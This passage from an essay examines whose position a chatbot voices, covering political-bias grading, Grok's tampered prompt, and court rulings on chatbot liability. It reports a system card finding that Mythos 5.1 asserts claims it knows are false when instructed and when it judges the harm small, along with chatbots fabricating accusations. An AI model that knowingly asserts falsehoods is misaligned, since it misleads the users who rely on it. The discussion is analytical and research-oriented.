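A developer that grades its own models has reasons to want a good score. Fortune (2025) reported that American developers were dealing with the Trump administration's rules for government purchases, and that complaints about bias could become serious business risks. Anthropic published its test so that others could run it, which helps, and had other models repeat some of the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of individual judgments about even-handedness, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that the models were much more consistent than people.

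Agreement of 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs passed. If two graders each passed 90 percent of the pairs, roughly the average for the six models, and chose them independently, they would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92 percent is therefore a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On the same assumption, the human raters hardly did better than chance, which may mean that people don't share a clear idea of what even-handed writing is.

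The two models also disagreed about polite, neutral replies that didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, reports that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one reply was of this kind. The disagreement was greatest for Llama 4. A developer's own view of neutrality could affect whether a polite non-answer is graded as fair to the user.

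Judging whether a model follows a whole specification seems harder still. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge replies against OpenAI's Spec. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model pushed back when a user asked it to rework some material. Gemini approved, citing the rule that the assistant should act like a conscientious employee, but Claude objected that the user had only asked for a transformation of text, which the Spec allows. If careful readers can't agree on whether an answer follows the text, a company can't easily say that the answer was outside its spokesperson's instructions.

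Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should publish how they get their models to follow a specification and how closely the models follow it. This would also help determine whose position a reply states, because a developer that had published a figure showing that its chatbot often took sides on abortion could hardly claim later that it hadn't known.

### Whose neutrality it is

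Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained Claude's character partly by rewarding replies that come closer to statements written in Claude's voice. One statement, about topics such as abortion rights, includes "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Claude could believe this claim about its own role, or only accept it and reason from it. Another statement describes answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This concerns how Claude comes across, and would fit a person who hides her politics as well as one who has none.

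A Claude that had taken the statement about its role to heart would give the same balanced answers as one that had only learned to avoid sounding partisan. Both would score well on even-handedness, so the score doesn't distinguish them. They might differ if someone argued that Claude's role did include giving an opinion, for instance because a user had no one else to ask. A model reasoning from the statement would have to consider whether the argument was any good, while a model that only avoided sounding partisan could ignore it.

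Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets customers choose other positions. Companies that use Claude through its programming interface don't have to follow the even-handedness standard and may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged that the claims would do little harm. Ren and colleagues found models doing much the same under pressure, but the Mythos 5.1 finding adds the condition about harm. The model seems to distinguish between false claims it will assert and those it won't, as a press officer might be willing to exaggerate a product's popularity but not to deny that it is dangerous.

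A model's statements about itself are the hardest to assign. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the model's most frequent concern was that its reports about itself might not be valid, and it often said that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic makes nearly the same point about Claude's reports in the constitution it uses in training, so what sounds like independent caution could be a learned position like any other, even if it is also correct.

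### The line that xAI disowned

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people on the social network X, most of whom had asked about something else. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics. Cheddar reported that another exchange was about the streaming service Max.

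xAI published an explanation late the next day, which VentureBeat quoted at length. The company said that at about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and this violated xAI's internal policies and core values. According to Newsday (2025), an xAI employee had made the change, though the company didn't say which one. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI adds that the change had got around its normal review of prompts, and that it would put in more checks.

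If xAI's account is accurate, the words weren't the company's position. In Goffman's terms, Grok was the animator and composed the sentences, but they had no principal, meaning a party committed to what they said. Grok fits neither of Lackey's examples of spokespeople who get things wrong, the careless one and the whistleblower, because it was apparently following its prompt. It was more like a press officer who finds a forged memo in her folder and reads it out in good faith. Lackey's rule for careless spokespeople would probably still make xAI responsible for retracting the statement, because the public heard it from the company's usual channel. On Ludwig's account, xAI could disown the statement because the company had never given the instruction.

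xAI did roughly what a company does in that situation, though slowly. In Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok's replies on the subject stop within a few hours and someone deletes many of them, but xAI ignores reporters' questions for more than a day. Deleting the replies withdrew them without telling the people who had read them why they had appeared. A day's silence may be fair while a company finds out what happened, and it is much shorter than six months of complaints. But The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February. A firm whose press room lets in forged memos twice in three months has some responsibility for what its press officers read out, even if it never meant any of it.

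On Lackey's account, what xAI believed depends on its leaders and not on its official statement. Cheddar observed that Musk, too, was preoccupied with South African racial politics. His interest doesn't show that xAI's leaders shared a view on the subject, or who edited the prompt, but it does show why readers might have taken Grok's replies for his opinion.

The spokesperson reading explains why reporters put their questions about the episode to xAI and why xAI answered them, but it doesn't explain what Grok did with the instruction. A press officer with a genuine memo about South Africa would understand what it was for and wouldn't bring it up when someone asked for a shortstop's batting record. Someone who had accepted a premise about South Africa, as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence, would also have no reason to apply it to baseball. Grok would have had no reason to mention the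 claim there even if it had believed it.

The speech-rule reading fits better, because an instruction to say something about a topic seems to have affected Grok's replies to nearly every question, relevant or not. Even so, Grok didn't simply recite a line. One reply that Platformer quotes calls the claim "highly debated" and, citing a campaign group, says that some people argue white farmers face disproportionate violence. Developers train models to write in this balanced style, but here Grok used it on a subject nobody had raised. The instruction may have asked for a balanced treatment, or it may have asked Grok to endorse the claim and the fine-tuning softened the result. The replies alone aren't enough to tell which. A balanced reply also isn't always neutral, since describing a claim as debated makes it look more respectable if the evidence is mostly against it.

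People could find out what had happened only because the change was in the system prompt, which xAI could inspect. The Decoder reports that xAI restored the earlier version and that the system prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can compare Grok's standing instructions with its answers. Fine-tuning can also give a model a position, but it leaves no written instruction to inspect. If the same employee had slipped a few thousand slanted examples into Grok's training data, the replies might have changed more gradually and on fewer subjects, and outsiders would have had to ask Grok a great many questions to discover the change.

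## Whose statement courts and the public take it to be

xAI could announce that Grok's replies about South Africa weren't its position, but a company can say that about any embarrassing reply. Someone who loses money or a good name because of a chatbot can ask a court whose statement it was. Courts in Canada, Germany and the United States have now heard such cases. Philosophers have also run surveys on what people mean when they say that a company believes something or that a machine lied.

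### The airline's chatbot

On the day in November 2022 that Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that people who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for a refund of the difference, but the airline refused.

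Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. He thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline said the correct rule was available on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

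Rivers compared the chatbot to a web page, not to a press officer. The airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, and he didn't need to know. The airline's own description of the chatbot as a representative was closer to Ludwig's account of spokespeople. That description should have hurt the airline's case, because a representative's words can count as the company's.

### Answering for a statement and believing it

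A human agent who gave Moffatt the same wrong answer on the phone might have misremembered the rule and believed what she said, or made something up to end the call. Under the test Rivers applied, a customer has to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. He doesn't have to show that the agent believed her answer.

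He doesn't have to show that the company believed it either, and Air Canada didn't. Its web page and its refund decisions both followed the opposite rule, so on List and Pettit's functional view it believed that nobody could claim the fare after travelling. So a company can be held responsible for a statement that neither it nor the speaker believes.

It would also be strange to call the chatbot's answer Air Canada's position on refunds, because the airline had a position and the chatbot got it wrong. The spokesperson reading requires the model to voice a line its developer has set, which is more than the developer being answerable for what the model says. With neutrality on abortion, the developer both chose the line and would probably have to answer for it.

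A legislature could make an automated business liable for its own false statements by giving it corporate personhood. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions that Delaware officials have proposed a legal structure that would do this for firms that run autonomously. But registering such a firm wouldn't give it beliefs, just as registering an ordinary company doesn't settle the argument between Gilbert and the rejectionists.

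### Google's own words, but nobody's conviction

In August 2025 Grok gave a German-speaking user on X a list of organizations that it said depended heavily on government money. One of them, the campaigning group Campact, denied receiving any. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact obtained a temporary injunction against xAI.

The Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) treated the claim as false because xAI had a chance to support it and did not. It held that users would take the reply as a statement of fact although a machine wrote it, partly because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. In only two sentences on responsibility, the court added that xAI had to answer for the reply as the account's operator and had made the statement its own by presenting it there.

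German judges developed the idea of making content one's own in earlier cases about websites. Under a later Munich ruling, LG München I (2026), a company makes content its own by visibly taking responsibility for it in the eyes of a sensible average user. Ludwig similarly argues that a spokesman's role depends on what the public recognizes. But the judges worked out for themselves what an average user would think, without relying on evidence from actual users.

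The Munich case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google's search box suggested searching for a certain publisher together with the German word for a scam, and the overview for that search began by confirming that suspicion. It connected the publisher and a related company to unrelated firms, although none of the linked pages made that connection. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

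The court disagreed. It found that the overview presents results "in its own words and according to its own structure" (translation reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, 2026). Google had to answer for what the algorithms produced because only Google could influence them. Users' chance to check the links did not change this, just as a newspaper can be liable for a false front page even if the article inside would have corrected it. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue over the false connection, because the linked pages had never made it. That last reason is about giving injured people a defendant, so it would apply even to a chatbot with opinions of its own.

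LG München I came closest to the question of belief when it considered Google's freedom of expression. German law strongly protects opinions, even harsh or badly supported ones, and the court classed the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion. But it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because it saw the AI-generated opinion as the result of an algorithm, not a conviction that the people expressing it had reached. It regarded AI search mainly as a business activity.

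So the court attributed to Google an opinion that, by the court's own description, expressed nobody's conviction. This is consistent if "Google's statement" means a statement that Google has to answer for. The court didn't hold that companies never have convictions, though a rejectionist might welcome the result. If Google's managers had investigated the publisher and concluded that it was dishonest, the company would presumably have had a stronger claim to protection.

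That could matter for mandated positions. When a developer's staff work out what their chatbot should tell people about machine consciousness, the answer expresses a conclusion that at least some of them reached. A court that followed this reasoning might treat the answer more like a company's opinion than an automated search summary, and would have to look at how the company arrived at it, as de Ridder does. But both German orders are provisional, and other courts may disagree.

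### American courts and the state of mind of a company

In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that this wouldn't protect a company whose model writes a false accusation that appears in none of its sources, because the company helped create the accusation. But plaintiffs can still lose on other grounds.

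Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organization. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that a Georgia court dismissed the claim, citing OpenAI's warnings about mistakes and the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the answer. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the judge also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent, after OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) adds that Walters, as a public figure, couldn't show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

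The Georgia judge's view of the warnings is hard to reconcile with the reading of a chatbot as its developer's spokesperson. If no reasonable person would take ChatGPT's answers as statements of fact, a developer couldn't use it to announce anything. But the judge was considering an accusation that the journalist had reason to doubt, and users may take a chatbot's account of its maker's own products more seriously.

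Actual malice is also at issue in a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbots invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google doesn't claim that the accusations are true. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case proceed in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She didn't decide whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that such output can be.

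Nine months earlier, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had noted that the relevant knowledge must be Google's, not the AI's. Starbuck says the false statements continued after he alerted executives on X in 2023 and 2024, corresponded with a Google employee, and had letters delivered to the legal department in 2025. If he proves this, a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Lackey would count the people with authority to settle the company's view, which might leave out the employee who answered Starbuck's complaints. On a view like Bird's, that employee's knowledge could be enough. The philosophers' disagreement could therefore affect who wins in this part of the law, unlike in Moffatt's case.

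Starbuck also cites the chatbot's own statements as evidence. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Claims Journal reports that Adams called this theory sensational but wouldn't rule out, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, that the AI can review and understand its own programming. The chatbot also allegedly admitted giving false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google answers that such an admission is unreliable because Starbuck himself claims the chatbot keeps getting facts wrong. Google has a point, and Anthropic's doubts about Claude's reports on its own consciousness suggest another reason for doubt. A model that describes its own training may only be writing what an accused chatbot would plausibly write, whereas a human whistleblower could have learned about a bias by sitting in the meeting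 where managers planned it.

| Case | Basis for holding the company responsible | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt (Canada) | The chatbot was part of the airline's website. | The airline must have been careless. Nobody had to believe the answer. |
| Campact (Hamburg) | xAI presented Grok's replies on the account it ran. | The court didn't discuss anyone's. |
| Publishers (Munich) | Google offered the AI and controlled its algorithms. | Nobody's, for the injunction. The lack of a human conviction weakened Google's claim to free expression. |
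| Walters (Georgia) | None, because the warnings and the circumstances kept the answer from counting as a factual claim. | OpenAI was neither negligent nor malicious. |
| Starbuck (Delaware) | Undecided. | Google must have known the statements were false or been reckless about it. |

### What people mean by "the company believes"

Courts can define attribution as they need it, but Gilbert starts from what people ordinarily say. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, asked people to rate how natural various sentences about an imaginary firm, Acme Corporation, sounded. People rated sentences saying that Acme believed, wanted or intended something as much more natural than sentences saying that it was in pain or getting depressed. If people shared Cohen's view that believing is a matter of feeling, they should have found "Acme believes" about as strange as "Acme is in pain".

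The contrast between crediting groups with beliefs and crediting them with feelings may be less sharp than it looks. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, argued that the two sets of sentences also differed in how much context they gave. Saying what a company believes tells the reader something about its situation, while "Acme is feeling upset" doesn't. When a sentence also explained what the company was upset about, people found it easier to accept. In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010) compared people in the United States and Hong Kong and found that the reluctance to credit groups with experiences depends partly on culture.

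None of this shows that people mean "Acme believes" literally. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argued in *Thinking Things and Feeling Things* that people tend to take such sentences to be about a group's members, much as Quinton understood talk of the industrial working class. If so, Gilbert can't use how common the sentences are as evidence for beliefs that belong to a group and not to its members.

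Their result doesn't establish the summative account either, because people may understand different sentences in different ways. "The company believes its staff deserve a raise" might suggest what the managers think, while "the company believes the claim is without merit" sounds like a lawyer's letter. Ratings of how natural a sentence sounds can't distinguish these readings. It would be more useful to ask people whether the sentence could still be true if every director privately disagreed. Those who said yes would be using "believes" either roughly as Gilbert does or to mean only that the company has an official line.

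### What people ascribe to machines

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave participants short stories in which a human or a robot says something deceptive. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot intended to deceive and had lied as they were to say this of the human, and they blamed the two to a similar extent. Since a liar has to disbelieve what she says, calling the robot a liar seems to credit it with a belief.

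That inference is weaker than it looks, because someone who says that a broken fuel gauge "lied" doesn't think it had a belief about the tank. Kneer's participants also ascribed an intention and blame, but they were judging a fictional robot whose behavior the story presented as deceptive, not a real chatbot following the instructions of its developer, a company that could also be blamed.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On most of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers prompted models to be more neutral, respondents saw less slant.

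The study measures slant in the wording, not whose opinion readers think the wording expresses. A reader who notices that an answer about gun control favors one side might suppose that the company wanted it that way, that the chatbot has liberal views, or that it has picked up the average opinion of the internet. The findings are compatible with all three. They do show that readers can hear a partisan position even when the developer has set a neutral one, as can happen with a press officer's statements.

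Researchers could test attribution directly by showing survey respondents the same answer about abortion and telling some that a press officer wrote it and others that a chatbot did. They could ask whose view it is, who should correct it if it's wrong, and whether the speaker would answer differently if the company changed its mind. They could also vary the topic, since people might take a chatbot's statement of a refund policy as the company's and its remark about enjoying a poem as the chatbot's own.

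### What usage can settle

Rejectionists have reason to distrust ordinary talk, since people say that a car doesn't want to start without concluding that cars have wants. Gilbert can still start from ordinary talk about group belief, but it doesn't determine how much of the ordinary meaning a theory must keep. On the functional view, a survey can't settle whether a drug company believes its pill is safe. Similarly, "ChatGPT thinks" may be only a convenient way of reporting what the chatbot wrote.

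How people treat a chatbot's statements matters more to whether it is its maker's spokesperson than to whether it has beliefs, because users can't give a chatbot a belief just by agreeing that it has one. If Ludwig is right that speaking for someone requires a practice that people accept, then public acceptance is part of what makes someone a spokesperson. Users would help create that role for a chatbot if they came to treat its statements about its maker's products as the maker's own, and complained to the maker when those statements were wrong. Rulings like the one against Air Canada may encourage this, since people learn whom to complain to partly from who has had to pay.
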